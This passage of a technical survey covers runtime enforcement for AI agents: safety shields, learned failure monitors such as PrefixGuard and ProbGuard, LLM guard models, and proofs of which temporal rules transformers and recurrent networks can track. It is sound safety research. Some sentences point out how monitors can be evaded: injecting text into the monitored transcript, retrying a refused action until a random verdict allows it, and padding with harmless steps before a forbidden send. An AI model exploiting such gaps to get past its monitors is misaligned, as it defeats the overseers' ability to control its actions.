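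The specification must also be *realisable*, which means that some strategy satisfies it against every move that the model allows. If the wind could push even a standing vehicle, it could eventually push the vehicle past position 4 from anywhere. The algorithm would then remove all 15 states, and no shield would exist. Adding possible events to a model makes it safer to rely on, but also makes the shield stricter and can rule out every action. Könighofer and colleagues describe a compromise by Jansen and colleagues, who compute the probability that each action will satisfy the rule and block actions whose probability is below a chosen threshold. This permits some risk, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

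Finally, the game has to be small enough to solve. The time to solve a safety game grows only in proportion to its number of states and transitions, but those numbers can grow very quickly with the specification. Bloem and colleagues tested nine combinations of rules for a bus arbiter on a laptop. Four examples show how unevenly the cost rises:

| States in the specification | Output signals | Time to compute the shield |
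|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0.1 s |
| 15 | 5 | 65 s |
| 18 | 4 | 242 s |
| 12 | 7 | no result after one hour |

Two other combinations also ran for an hour without a result. Longer deadlines can also increase the computation time. For one common type of rule, extending the deadline from 12 to 16 steps raised the time from 5.4 to 377 seconds, but for another type, a deadline of 256 steps took only 34 seconds. Bloem and colleagues expect few problems in practice because the critical rules of a system are usually simple.

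When the whole game is too large to analyse, a shield can instead analyse the next few steps while the target is running. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that does this between the target's decisions. Its calculation time has no upper limit, so it is unsuitable for targets that cannot safely wait, such as a moving vehicle.

### Clocks, real numbers and continuous motion

The shields above work in discrete steps with a finite number of states. Several extensions relax this, each at some cost.

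*It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) adds clocks that measure continuous time. One of its examples is a light that must go off between one and five time units after it goes on. A halting monitor could not enforce this deadline, but a timed shield can switch the light off itself. The shield may take over at the last moment before further delay would leave the winning region, even though the target has made no error. This intervention is occasionally unnecessary, since the target might have acted just in time.

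Real-valued signals cause a different problem. A standard shield treats each comparison in a rule as an independent yes-or-no variable, so it can require a combination that no number satisfies. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an engine whose air-fuel ratio error must stay below 0.2 in one mode and below 0.02 in another. A standard shield may require an error that is below 0.02 but not below 0.2. Wu and colleagues rule out such combinations when they compute the shield. At runtime, their shield first predicts a suitable number from recent values and calls a slower solver if the prediction breaks the rule. They computed shields for 13 specifications in about a second or less each, and a correction took at most half a millisecond.

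However, their shield corrects only the signal. In the engine test, it kept the reported error within its limits, which protects other components that use the signal, but the physical mixture could still be wrong. Keeping the mixture itself within limits would require a model of how the engine responds.

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to rules about many kinds of data. Suppose the surroundings supply a whole number x at each step and the target answers with a whole number y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is 10 or more, the current y must not exceed x. When x is 5 and then 10, the target's second answer must be exactly 10, so the shield changes an answer of 11 to 10. To compute the shield, the method replaces the comparisons with yes-or-no variables and adds a formula that records which combinations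 are possible for each input. This requires a theory of the data in which an algorithm can decide whether the formulas involved are true, as it can for linear arithmetic on whole numbers.

The extra range makes shields less permissive. A shield that interferes as little as possible needs the full list of combinations and the whole winning region, which take a lot of computation. Versions that need less computation remain safe but override some harmless outputs. Rodríguez and colleagues report an average of 0.16 milliseconds to produce an output, compared with 0.56 for Wu and colleagues' method. The real gain is probably smaller, because the second figure appears to add the times for two alternative cases, one in which the prediction succeeds and one in which the solver has to take over.

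Physical systems often have limits on speed, acceleration or other rates of change. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, treat these limits as rules about differences between successive states. If the states are positions, a speed limit concerns first differences and an acceleration limit concerns second differences. Cano et al. prove that a shield for differences of order k has to store k past states. Their algorithm saves computation by skipping regions already found to be unsafe.

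Könighofer and colleagues point out that computing the least restrictive enforcer is undecidable for fully continuous motion, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, therefore check safety while the system runs instead of solving a game in advance. They describe safe behaviour with a *hybrid automaton*, which has a finite number of modes and differential equations for the motion within each mode. Their enforcer calculates which states the motion can reach and delays, suppresses or inserts commands where necessary.

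In a cruise control example, a car must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. The controller issues commands once per second, but the enforcer can also act between commands. It delays an acceleration command from 1.0 to 1.29 seconds, inserts a command to hold speed at 5.22 seconds, suppresses another acceleration command at 9 seconds and inserts a deceleration command at 10.67 seconds.

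The specification behind this precise timing is cautious. The automaton allows acceleration only when the gap is at least 100 metres, so it delays the first command even though the car is 95 metres behind and slower than the one in front. The example also assumes that the car in front drives at a constant 50 km/h, so the calculation no longer holds if that car brakes.

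## How learned monitors are built

A shield needs a specification and a model. The developers of an AI agent that browses the web or serves customers may not have written these, but they may have thousands of recorded runs. A learned monitor uses those runs in place of the specification, the model or both.

### From an action to a verdict

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, train a monitor to warn when an agent's run is heading for failure. It processes each step of the run as follows:

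1. A parser copies the action, tool name, arguments, result and status into a record with fixed fields.
2. An encoder turns the record's text into 4,096 numbers, which reflect how often particular words and word pairs occur in it.
3. A small network sorts the step into 16 or 32 event categories. The categories have no preset meaning, because training shapes them.
4. A recurrent network combines the result with its *hidden state*, a list of 16 or 32 numbers that summarises all earlier steps, and updates that state.
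5. A final layer turns the hidden state into a risk score between 0 and 1.
6. If the score reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alert.

The hidden state serves the same purpose as the bit in the read-send machine. In a network trained on that rule, a read should change the hidden state so that every later send gets a high score. This behaviour depends entirely on the weights learned in training. Unlike a compiled monitor, a learned monitor has a threshold, and lowering it catches more violations but also causes more false blocks.

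PrefixGuard only raises alerts. An enforcer also has to act on them, for example by refusing the action, ending the run or adding a warning to the agent's instructions. PrefixGuard scores a step after the tool has returned its result, but an enforcer needs the score before the action takes effect. Its training examples should therefore contain only what is known by then.

### Where the labels come from

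Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels on recorded traces, so the monitor learns whatever the labels mark.

Labels can come from a compiled rule. The read-send machine can run over any number of traces and mark each send it would stop. These labels are exact and take very little computation, but a network trained on them can at best match the two-state machine. Training on them is still useful for experiments on what networks can learn, or when the machine gets clean events from a simulator during training but the finished monitor has to work from images or text.

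Observed failures are another source of labels, since tests of agents usually record whether the task succeeded, but they give only one label for a whole run. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, point out that a failed run may begin with good steps that also occur in successful runs. Labelling every step in a failed run "failed" therefore gives the same behaviour contradictory labels. Huang and colleagues label a partial run as risky only if the run fails within a chosen number of further steps, called the *horizon*. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) keeps the single label and trains the model to find the few turns that explain it.

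The third source is human judgement. Pan and colleagues reviewed runs by hand and wrote their criteria into a codebook. A language model then used the codebook to find the first critical error that the agent never corrected. On 150 runs that people had also labelled, 80% of the model's choices were within one step of the human choices, and the resulting labels for beginnings of runs agreed 89.8% of the time. A monitor that fits such labels perfectly also reproduces the judge's mistakes, but human judgement can cover rules that have no formula, such as a ban on messages that reveal confidential information.

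### Classifiers that read the trace

A recurrent network has the same parts as an automaton. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the network by a starting state, a function that computes the next state from the current state and event, and a function that accepts or rejects each state. But the network's state is a list of real numbers, and training determines both functions. The computation per event stays the same as the trace grows.

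A transformer keeps earlier events in its input, called the *context*, and computes how much weight to give each of them when it scores the latest one. It can refer directly to a read from hundreds of events ago if the read is still in the context, but the computation per event grows with the length of the trace.

Simpler classifiers can also work. Pan and colleagues use logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, on 49 measurements of the run so far. Some are counts of repeated actions, loops and errors. Others show how much the agent's answers vary when it gets the same question several times. Across five underlying models on two web benchmarks, the classifier gave a partial run heading for failure a higher score than one still on track between 65% and 85% of the time.

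### A probabilistic model of the target

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) fits a model of the target's behavior and uses it to calculate the chance of a future violation. One of its examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

Experts first choose yes-or-no questions that matter for the rule, which in the stove example are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is one abstract state. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. The robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 of those times, a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard can also add one to the count of every possible transition, so that a transition missing from a small sample does not get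 probability zero. These probabilities form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one.

The probability of staying safe from state s, written P(s), is zero if s is unsafe. Otherwise it is an average over the possible next states t:

P(s) = Σ (probability of moving from s to t) × P(t)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot in the kitchen with the stove on finishes safely without leaving with probability 0.7 and leaves with probability 0.3. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.8. If P is the probability of eventually finishing safely from a given location, then P(kitchen) = 0.7 + 0.3 × P(outside) and P(outside) = 0.8 × P(kitchen), which gives about 0.92 and 0.74. A monitor that intervenes when P is below 0.9 would not act while the robot was in the kitchen, but would act as soon as it left.

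A shield would let the robot walk out as long as it could still get back in time, whereas ProbGuard estimates whether the robot will come back. For rules with deadlines, ProbGuard combines the chain with a countdown automaton, much as a shield's algorithm combines the rule with its model of the surroundings.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with an agent based on the language model GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a description of the risk to its prompt and let it reconsider.

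| Response | Intervenes below | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| reconsider | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevents most unsafe behaviour, but the agent then completes only one task in ten. Letting the agent reconsider leads to less unsafe behaviour and more completed tasks than stopping it at 0.5. But the added text is advice that the agent can ignore.

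Wang and colleagues calculate that, to estimate the probability of a violation to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the chain needs 185 to 1,016 runs for their driving models and 530 to about 100,000 for the household ones. A stronger guarantee, which covers more properties, is not feasible for driving because the car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps, and tiny errors in the rare transitions can grow by a factor of 10 million or more in the final probability. The experiments used only 30 runs per task or driving scenario, so the formal bound does not apply to them.

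The bound also doesn't show whether the abstract states are the right ones. For the read-send rule, a chain whose states record only the latest event would give the same forecast whether or not the target had read a file ten steps earlier. More data would not fix this, and the experts would have to make the states also record whether the target has read a file, which the compiled machine stores as a bit.

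### Learning from failed runs

PrefixGuard needs no expert to choose its states. Huang and colleagues collected 62,227 runs from four benchmarks, which covered 17 agent programs and 39 language models. They used 70% of the runs for training and the rest for tuning and testing. They set the alert threshold so that about 10% of successful runs should trigger a false alarm. With a horizon of three steps, the results on the test runs were:

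| Benchmark | Runs collected | Failed runs with a warning | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 6,047 | 51.4% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| τ²-Bench | 10,832 | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| SkillsBench | 10,951 | 74.1% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| TerminalBench | 34,397 | 96.4% | 9.5% | 22.4% |

The lead is the share of a failed run remaining at the first alert, or zero if there was no alert. On WebArena, where runs last about nine steps, a lead of 3.5% is well under one step. Monitors trained to predict failure at any later point gave average leads of 40% to 62% and warned of 66% to 88% of failures. Every task in the test set also appeared in the training set, and Huang and colleagues have not measured how well the monitor works on new tasks or agents.

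The full text of the steps seems to matter more than their order. A recurrent network that received only each tool's name and status was clearly worse than PrefixGuard at ranking risky beginnings on every benchmark. A network that received the full records but kept no sequential state did slightly worse than PrefixGuard on two benchmarks and slightly better on the other two. Predicting failures well is therefore little evidence that a network can track a rule such as read-send, which depends on order.

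People can inspect PrefixGuard's judgements through a finite automaton built from the same event categories. The algorithm arranges the training runs in a tree and merges branches if their failure rates are similar and stay similar after the same next events. The resulting automata had 5 to 32 states on average and kept about 91% of the recurrent network's ranking quality. In one example, two agents tried to repair a customer's picture messaging, and one failed. The failed run first reached an alert state at step 13, and its path showed the agent repeating repairs without changing the phone's network mode.

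Merging states by failure rate can discard the information needed to check a rule. Huang and colleagues considered a rule that an agent must read data between any two writes. One state of the automaton contained both runs that had already broken this rule and runs that had complied.

They also checked 359 customer service runs against five written rules, such as one that lets an agent cancel only pending orders. Agents broke at least one rule in 21 of the 265 successful runs and 19 of the 94 failed runs. A monitor that predicted failure perfectly and stopped every run that would fail would therefore miss 21 runs with violations and stop 75 in which the check found none.

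### Language models that read the rule

A language model can classify a proposed action as allowed or not, given a prompt that contains the rule in ordinary words, the transcript so far and the action. To change the rule, its owner edits a sentence instead of collecting new labels.

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes *guard models*, separate models that assess another model's inputs or outputs. One of them, AgentDoG, assesses an agent's full run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) lists a related system, AgentForesight, in which a 7-billion-parameter language model audits each prefix of a run. According to *TrajectoryDB* (2026), OpenAI introduced monitoring for its long-running agents that covers the whole evolving run instead of individual actions.

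For the read-send rule, such a model has to check the transcript for an earlier read of a protected file each time the agent tries to send something, and recognise that "open the salary spreadsheet" counts as one. The transcript contains text that the agent wrote or fetched, so the agent can influence the monitor through its input, even if it cannot change the monitor's code.

Huang and colleagues tested the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a judge without further training. It scored between 0.08 and 0.45 on the four benchmarks, while PrefixGuard scored between 0.56 and 0.84. A score of 1 means that all risky beginnings were ranked above the others. But the judge had to predict failure within three steps, which is a different task from checking an action against a written rule.

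### A neural network built from a formula

Not all neural monitors are learned. *Neural-Symbolic Monitoring and Adaptation* (Perotti, d'Avila Garcez and Boella, 2015) describes RuleRunner, which translates an LTL formula into a recurrent network without training data.

RuleRunner compiles the formula into a monitor made of small neural networks, one for each operator. The network for "or" has an input neuron for each possible truth value of its two parts, a hidden neuron for each cell of the truth table, and an output neuron for each possible result (true, false or undecided). An algorithm calculates the weights so that a hidden neuron fires only when its cell applies. Further connections pass each result to the next operator up, and the top operator's result is the verdict.

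Learning is an optional second stage. Suppose a security rule forbids users from logging in twice without logging out, but a manager decides that double logins from one laboratory are harmless. The manager relabels those traces, and training adjusts the weights of a single operator to fit them. In a test, Perotti and colleagues started with a monitor for "a or b" and trained it on traces labelled according to "a and b". Training changed two entries in the truth table, and accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%. The new formula can still be read from the network, but it depends on the labelled examples.

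*Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator* (2021) describes a network that stacks soft versions of temporal operators and learns from labelled traces which formula they should express.

### When a learned monitor is sound

Suppose a learned monitor is deterministic, so it always gives the same trace the same verdict, and it halts the target the first time it rejects a prefix. Let A be the set of traces for which the monitor accepts every finite prefix. Any trace outside A has a first rejected prefix, and no continuation of that prefix belongs to A. A is therefore a safety property, because every trace that violates it has such a bad prefix. The monitor enforces A exactly, even if nobody can write A down.

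A monitor is sound for a rule only if every trace it accepts complies with the rule. It avoids false blocks only if it also accepts every trace that complies. Suppose the rule forbids sending after a read. A monitor whose hidden state loses track of a read after a thousand events is unsound, because it accepts a trace with a read, a thousand writes and a send. A compiled monitor accepts exactly the traces that comply by construction, provided that Schneider's integrity condition holds.

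If a language model samples its answers at random, it can give different verdicts on the same trace, so A is not a fixed set. An agent that keeps repeating a refused action may eventually have it allowed.

Testing a monitor on labelled traces can show that A is not inside R, since one accepted forbidden trace is enough, but it cannot prove containment, since infinitely many traces remain unchecked. Khmelnitsky and colleagues search for counterexamples systematically. They query the network on chosen sequences to build a small automaton that approximates it, then use an exact algorithm to compare the automaton with the rule. If the automaton accepts a forbidden sequence, they run the network on that sequence. If the network also accepts it, the monitor has missed a violation. Otherwise, the automaton is wrong about that sequence and they correct it. If they find no counterexample, they compare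 the network with the automaton on random sequences, so a positive result is only statistical.

In one experiment, researchers trained 30 networks on sequences labelled by random automata and kept only those with more than 95% accuracy on the training data. They then checked the networks in 138 cases against rules at least as permissive as the ones the networks had learned. In 122 cases, random testing found forbidden sequences that the network accepted. A systematic search found such sequences in 109 cases, using about a tenth as many queries. In 81 of those 109 cases, repeating part of the sequence produced many more errors.

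Seven further networks had to recognise chains of contact between people, as in tracing an epidemic. Their accuracy on test data averaged 99%, but all seven accepted forbidden sequences, so high accuracy did not establish containment. The search found counterexamples with just two people who had no recorded contact, usually in under a second. The valid chains in the training and test data had 5 to 15 people, so both datasets had the same gap. These networks judged complete sequences, and a halting monitor might have rejected some counterexamples at an earlier event.

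### Unwritten rules, raw inputs and early warnings

Despite this uncertainty, a learned monitor can handle rules that nobody has formalised. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), monitors that check only the structure of a trace cannot enforce policies that depend on the meaning of free text. For example, the read-send rule stops every message after a read, but a learned monitor could let "running ten minutes late" through and stop a message that quotes the file.

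A learned monitor can also work from raw inputs, such as web pages, error messages and conversations, without anyone defining every event in advance. It usually still needs some preparation. For example, PrefixGuard uses a parser for each benchmark, which a language model proposed from twelve sample steps before training.

A learned monitor can warn of a violation before it happens without a complete model of the surroundings, but it sometimes intervenes in runs that would have complied. Wang and colleagues tested one such monitor, ProbGuard, in a driving simulator, using seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of every violation, between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The shortest warning came too late to use because one check takes about 0.1 seconds. At a threshold of 0.7, the longest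 warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false alarm rate on safe drives was 100%.

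## Which temporal rules a sequence model can represent and learn

To enforce a rule exactly, a learned monitor needs weights that give the right verdict on every trace. Whether such weights exist depends on the network's architecture, but finding out whether training reaches them takes experiments. Both questions are easiest to study if we assume that the monitor receives every event correctly and that no event has dropped out of a transformer's context.

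### Recurrent networks can run any finite automaton

The standard construction gives the network one unit for each pair of a state and an event, such as "no file read" and "send". After each event, exactly one unit has the value 1 and all others have the value 0. The unit for state q and event a computes

max(0, s + e − 1)

Here s is the sum of the previous values of all units whose state and event lead to q, and e is 1 if the current event is a and 0 otherwise. Only one unit was on at the previous step, so s is 1 if the automaton is now in state q and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 only if the automaton is in q and the event is a. All the numbers are small integers, so no rounding errors build up, and the network matches the automaton on traces of any length.

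Simple rules need fewer units. For the switch rule, the network can store a single number h, which is 0 after an even number of toggles and 1 after an odd number. If x is 1 for a toggle and 0 for any other event, the update is

new h = max(0, h + x) − 2 × max(0, h + x − 1)

A toggle turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, and every other event leaves h as it was.

A *regular language* is a set of sequences that some finite automaton recognises. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, note that recurrent networks can recognise all regular languages even if they store each number in a fixed number of bits. Conversely, a hidden state of D numbers with k bits each has at most 2^(kD) possible values, so every such network is itself a finite automaton. With 32 numbers, as in the larger version of PrefixGuard, and 32 bits per number, the automaton has up to 2^1024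 states. The example rules need only two states, so training has to sort these hidden states correctly into two groups.

### How attention looks at the past

A transformer weighs the events in its context with *attention heads*, which are part of every layer. For each position in the trace, a head scores the other positions and uses the scores to decide which ones to take information from. Results about what transformers can represent depend on four details:

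- **Attention.** With *soft attention*, which real language models use, the head takes a weighted average over positions, and a higher score means a higher weight. With *hard attention*, it takes information only from the position with the highest score.
- **Masking.** A monitor can use only the past, so each position may attend only to earlier ones. *Strict* masking also stops a position from attending to itself.
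- **Precision.** Real computers store each number with a fixed number of bits.
- **Position information.** Most transformers add a code for each event's place in the sequence. The basic theorems leave this out, so the masking alone conveys the order of events.

### Hard attention matches linear temporal logic

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) proved in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* that transformers with hard attention, strict masking and no position information recognise exactly the languages that LTL formulas define. These are the *star-free* languages, which regular expressions can describe using union, concatenation and complement, without the star for unlimited repetition.

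The approval rule is therefore within reach, and a single head can judge a send:

1. It considers only events before the send.
2. It gives approvals and revocations a score of 1 and all other events a score of 0.
3. It picks the event with the highest score, and the latest one if there is a tie.
4. It returns 1 if that event is an approval and 0 otherwise.

If nobody has made a decision yet, all scores are 0, so the head selects the latest event of any kind and returns 0. For the read-send rule, the head gives a score of 1 only to reads and outputs whether a read has occurred.

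The switch rule is out of reach because LTL cannot express whether a count is even. Position information helps a little, but not enough for the switch rule. Yang and colleagues consider position codes made of sine waves with rational frequencies, which let a transformer recognise, for example, whether a whole trace has even length. With these codes, the model recognises exactly the regular languages in AC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. The classic regular language outside AC⁰ is *parity*, whether a particular symbol occurs an odd number of times. A transformer that recognised the switch rule could also solve parity, because one could append a send to any sequence of toggles and other events and check whether the result complies.

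Many real transformers let a position attend to itself. A hard-attention transformer that does this cannot represent any language in which it matters whether an event occurs once or several times in a row. It can still represent the read-send and approval rules, because immediately repeating an event never changes whether a trace complies with either rule.

Yang and colleagues also show that some rules need more layers than others. A rule that forbids three failed logins without a successful one in between, whatever unrelated events occur, needs three layers, and the same rule with four failed logins needs four. To handle the fourth login, a compiled monitor only needs its counter to go one higher.

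### Soft attention can represent "once" but not "since"

*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) assumes soft attention instead of hard attention, and fixed precision. With strict masking and no position information, such transformers recognise exactly the languages that LTL can define when its only temporal operator is "at some earlier point". This operator is the "once" of the read-send rule, except that it excludes the present.

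Fixed precision makes even this operator hard to compute. If a head spreads its weight evenly over a very large number of earlier reads, each weight rounds to zero, and the head returns the same result as if there had been no reads. Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer, which attends only to reads for which the first layer detected an earlier read. The first layer stops detecting earlier reads when there are too many, so the second layer attends to a limited number and its weights do not round to zero. "Once read" is true if either layer detects a read.

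The theorem also gives a test for other rules. A transformer of this kind can recognise a regular language exactly when the language's smallest automaton is *partially ordered*, meaning it never returns to a state after leaving it. To apply the test to the example rules, we add an error state to each machine for traces that have broken the rule. The read-send machine passes because it can only move from "no file read" to "file read" and from there to the error state. The approval machine fails because it can go from "not approved" to "approved" and back, and the switch machine fails for the same reason.

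In *Unique Hard Attention*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) explain why soft attention is weaker by proving that, at fixed precision, it is exactly as powerful as hard attention that breaks ties in favour of the earliest position. Such a head can find the first approval in a trace but has no general way to find the latest one. They suggest that position codes favouring recent events may work partly because they come closer to choosing the latest position.

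Checking only the next send instead of the whole trace makes no difference. In a trace without earlier sends, the monitor must still track whether the latest decision was an approval, and the automaton that does this also moves back and forth between two states.

### Local attention adds "yesterday"

Many transformers restrict some of their attention heads to a window of recent positions, mainly to save computation. Li and Cotterell (2026) show in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* that this restriction also changes what the model can represent. Heads that attend only to the previous event add the operator "yesterday", where "yesterday P" is true if P held one event ago. Combined with unrestricted heads, they can represent a rule such as "never send immediately after a read", which unrestricted heads alone cannot.

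Local heads without ordinary ones cannot represent the read-send rule, because their output depends only on a fixed number of recent events. A wider window doesn't help, and in theory a window of one is the best choice. Without position information, a head with a window of four can detect an approval among the last four events, but not whether it was the most recent event. Several layers with a window of one can reach equally far back and preserve the order.

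Adding "yesterday" is not enough to express the approval rule. By Li and Cotterell's criterion, a rule cannot be expressed even with "yesterday" if its smallest automaton has two different states that can each be reached from the other, and the same sequence of events leads each state back to itself. The approval machine has this pattern because an approval moves it from one state to the other, a revocation moves it back, and writing a note leaves both states unchanged. The switch machine has it too, with a toggle moving it in both directions.

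This architecture could represent the approval rule if a simple compiled filter removed every event except approvals, revocations and sends. Every permitted send would then come directly after an approval or another permitted send, so "yesterday" would be enough to check it. The filter would not help with the switch rule, because two toggles in a row also lead each state back to itself.

| Architecture | Read-send | Approval | Switch |
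|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, fixed precision | yes | yes | yes |
| Transformer with hard attention | yes | yes | no |
| The same with rational sine-wave positions | yes | yes | no |
| Transformer with soft attention, fixed precision | yes | no | no |
| The same with additional local heads | yes | no | no |
| Local heads only | no | no | no |

Every "no" means that the model will give the wrong verdict on some trace, whatever data it was trained on, though that trace may be very long. The theorems apply to networks of fixed size on traces of unlimited length, so a large enough transformer could still give the right verdict on every trace that fits into its context.

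### Deeper networks and shortcuts

A transformer can process longer traces correctly if it has more layers. Each event can be treated as a function from states to states. For the switch rule, a toggle swaps the two states and other events leave them unchanged. The first layer can combine neighbouring events in pairs, so that two toggles cancel out, and each later layer doubles the group size. Three layers cover 8 events, and nine cover 512.

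In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) report a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that the number of layers a transformer needs to recognise regular languages grows with the logarithm of the trace length. They note that the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training can find them.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) calls such methods *shortcuts* because they replace a long series of updates with one pass through far fewer layers. Some shortcuts use the same number of layers for every trace length. The paper derives these from Krohn–Rhodes theory, which breaks any finite automaton into simple parts. Some parts reset to a fixed state, like the approval machine, and others permute their states, like the switch machine.

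For the switch rule, one shortcut is to add up all the toggles at once and check whether the total is even. A recurrent network doesn't need the total, but a transformer that uses this shortcut must represent larger numbers as the trace grows and must have learned which are even. At fixed precision, the shortcut works only up to a certain length.

### Carrying the state from one event to the next

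Mozer and colleagues trace the difficulty to the direction of information flow. In a transformer, each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. If the monitor computes each new state from the old state and the latest event, the new state ends up in a higher layer than the old one, and after enough events there are no layers left. Running the same layers several times adds only a finite amount of depth.

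*State-space models* avoid this by passing information directly from one event to the next within the same layer. In a simple version, a layer stores a number h and updates it by

new h = a × h + b

where a and b depend on the current event. For the approval rule, an approval can set h to 1 (a = 0, b = 1), a revocation can set it to 0 (a = 0, b = 0), and all other events can leave it alone (a = 1, b = 0). For the switch rule, a toggle has to swap the two values, which works with a = −1 and b = 1.

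If the design doesn't allow *a* to be negative, the swap is impossible for a single stored number, because a larger *h* never leads to a smaller new *h* and a swap has to reverse the order of the two values. Whether a state-space model can follow the switch rule therefore depends on details such as the permitted range of *a*. Mozer and colleagues recommend better state-space models as one of several research directions.

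A language model can also write its state down. After each event, a monitor could output "approved" or "not approved", or "even" or "odd". The next verdict would then depend only on the last written state and the new event, so the switch rule would be no harder than the other two. Mozer and colleagues regard written reasoning as an inefficient workaround, since the model has to generate and store extra text. For a monitor of tool calls, one extra word per event may be acceptable, and people can read the written state.

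A model that writes down its state can still write it down wrong. If each update has an independent 0.01% chance of error, the chance of making 10,000 updates without an error is about 37%. In the approval rule, the next decision corrects the mistake, but a mistaken "even" or "odd" makes later verdicts wrong until a second mistake cancels it. The model also has to use what it has written. In one transcript from Mozer and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Thinking had to choose a number for the user to guess. It recorded 42 in its reasoning, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. A single transcript doesn't show how often this happens.

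### What training finds

In both of their studies, Li and Cotterell trained small transformers to recognise formal languages, to see what networks learn in practice. The training sequences had up to 40 symbols and the test sequences had 41 to 500. They trained each network 15 times, using every combination of five random starting points and three learning rates.

The 2025 study by Li and Cotterell tested transformers and *LSTMs*, a common type of recurrent network, on twelve languages. At least one transformer reached 100% accuracy on each of the five languages that met the theorem's condition, but none did on any of the other seven. For parity, which underlies the switch rule, the best transformer scored 52.1%, hardly better than guessing, while all the LSTMs scored 100%.

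The sequences in these tests were short enough for a head to spread its attention over all earlier positions without the weights rounding to zero, yet the transformers still did no better than the theorem predicts.

On every language, at least one LSTM reached 100%, but on five of the twelve, some training runs fell short. The recurrent networks that Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested could also have represented their automata exactly, but most still accepted forbidden sequences. Exact enforcement requires an architecture that can represent the rule, but training may still not find the right weights.

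The 2026 study measured accuracy and the length up to which a network made no errors on the test samples. Two of its languages resemble the example rules. The first contains every sequence in which a symbol b comes somewhere after a symbol a. If a is a read and b is a send, these are exactly the traces that break the read-send rule.

The second language resembles the approval rule. Its symbols can stand for approvals, revocations, sends and unrelated events. A sequence belongs to the language if its last decision (approval or revocation) is an approval and every send comes after it. The table gives averages over 15 runs for networks without position information.

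| Attention heads | Read-send language: accuracy | Error-free up to length | Approval-like language: accuracy | Error-free up to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 99.0% | 459 | 76.1% | 65 |
| Half local, window 1 | 100.0% | 484 | 98.6% | 73 |
| Half local, window 2 | 99.9% | 452 | 99.9% | 203 |
| Local only, window 4 | 74.9% | 0 | 99.1% | 0 |

On the read-send language, the best runs with ordinary heads made no errors at any tested length, in line with the theory. No network did this on the approval-like language. The networks with a window of two came closest, averaging 99.9% accuracy, but even the best of them was error-free only up to length 455.

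The networks with only local heads scored 99.1% on the approval-like language, although they could not have learned it. They had five layers with a window of four, so their verdict depended on at most the last 20 events. They gave the same verdict for an approval followed by 30 unrelated events as for a revocation followed by the same 30. Their errors began at the shortest test length. They probably scored so well because most test sequences contained a decision, or some other decisive event, among the last 20.

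A supervised agent may behave differently from the random sequences used in testing. For example, an agent whose approval to send a message has been revoked could read twenty harmless web pages and then send it anyway. A monitor that is unreliable over such long gaps might miss this violation every time, despite its 99.1% accuracy in testing. A low error rate on typical traces, especially short ones, therefore doesn't show that a monitor has learned the rule.

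Adding position information did not solve the problem and often made performance worse. With rotary encodings, a popular way to encode position, the networks with ordinary heads averaged 88.0% on the read-send language. Even the best run was error-free only up to length 406, although the basic architecture can represent the rule exactly. Li and Cotterell used small networks trained from scratch, so these numbers do not directly apply to large language models.

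In their 2025 study, Li and Cotterell also trained a classifier to read the automaton's state from the internal values of networks trained to predict permitted next symbols. For two languages within the theoretical limit, the predictions were perfect and the classifier could separate the states. For one language outside the limit, the best network predicted a permitted symbol 98.3% of the time, even though the classifier could not separate all the states.

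### Earlier experiments with flip-flop languages

The approval rule has the same structure as a *flip-flop*, a memory cell that stores one bit until the next write. In a flip-flop language, some instructions write a bit and others read it, and each read must return the bit from the most recent write. An approval writes 1, a revocation writes 0, and a send complies with the rule only if it reads 1.

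*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) reports that standard transformers fail to extrapolate on this task, although small transformers can represent the language. These findings are compatible with the later theorem, which assumes fixed precision, no position information and sequences of unlimited length. Jerad and colleagues attribute the failures to soft attention's inability to locate the most recent write.

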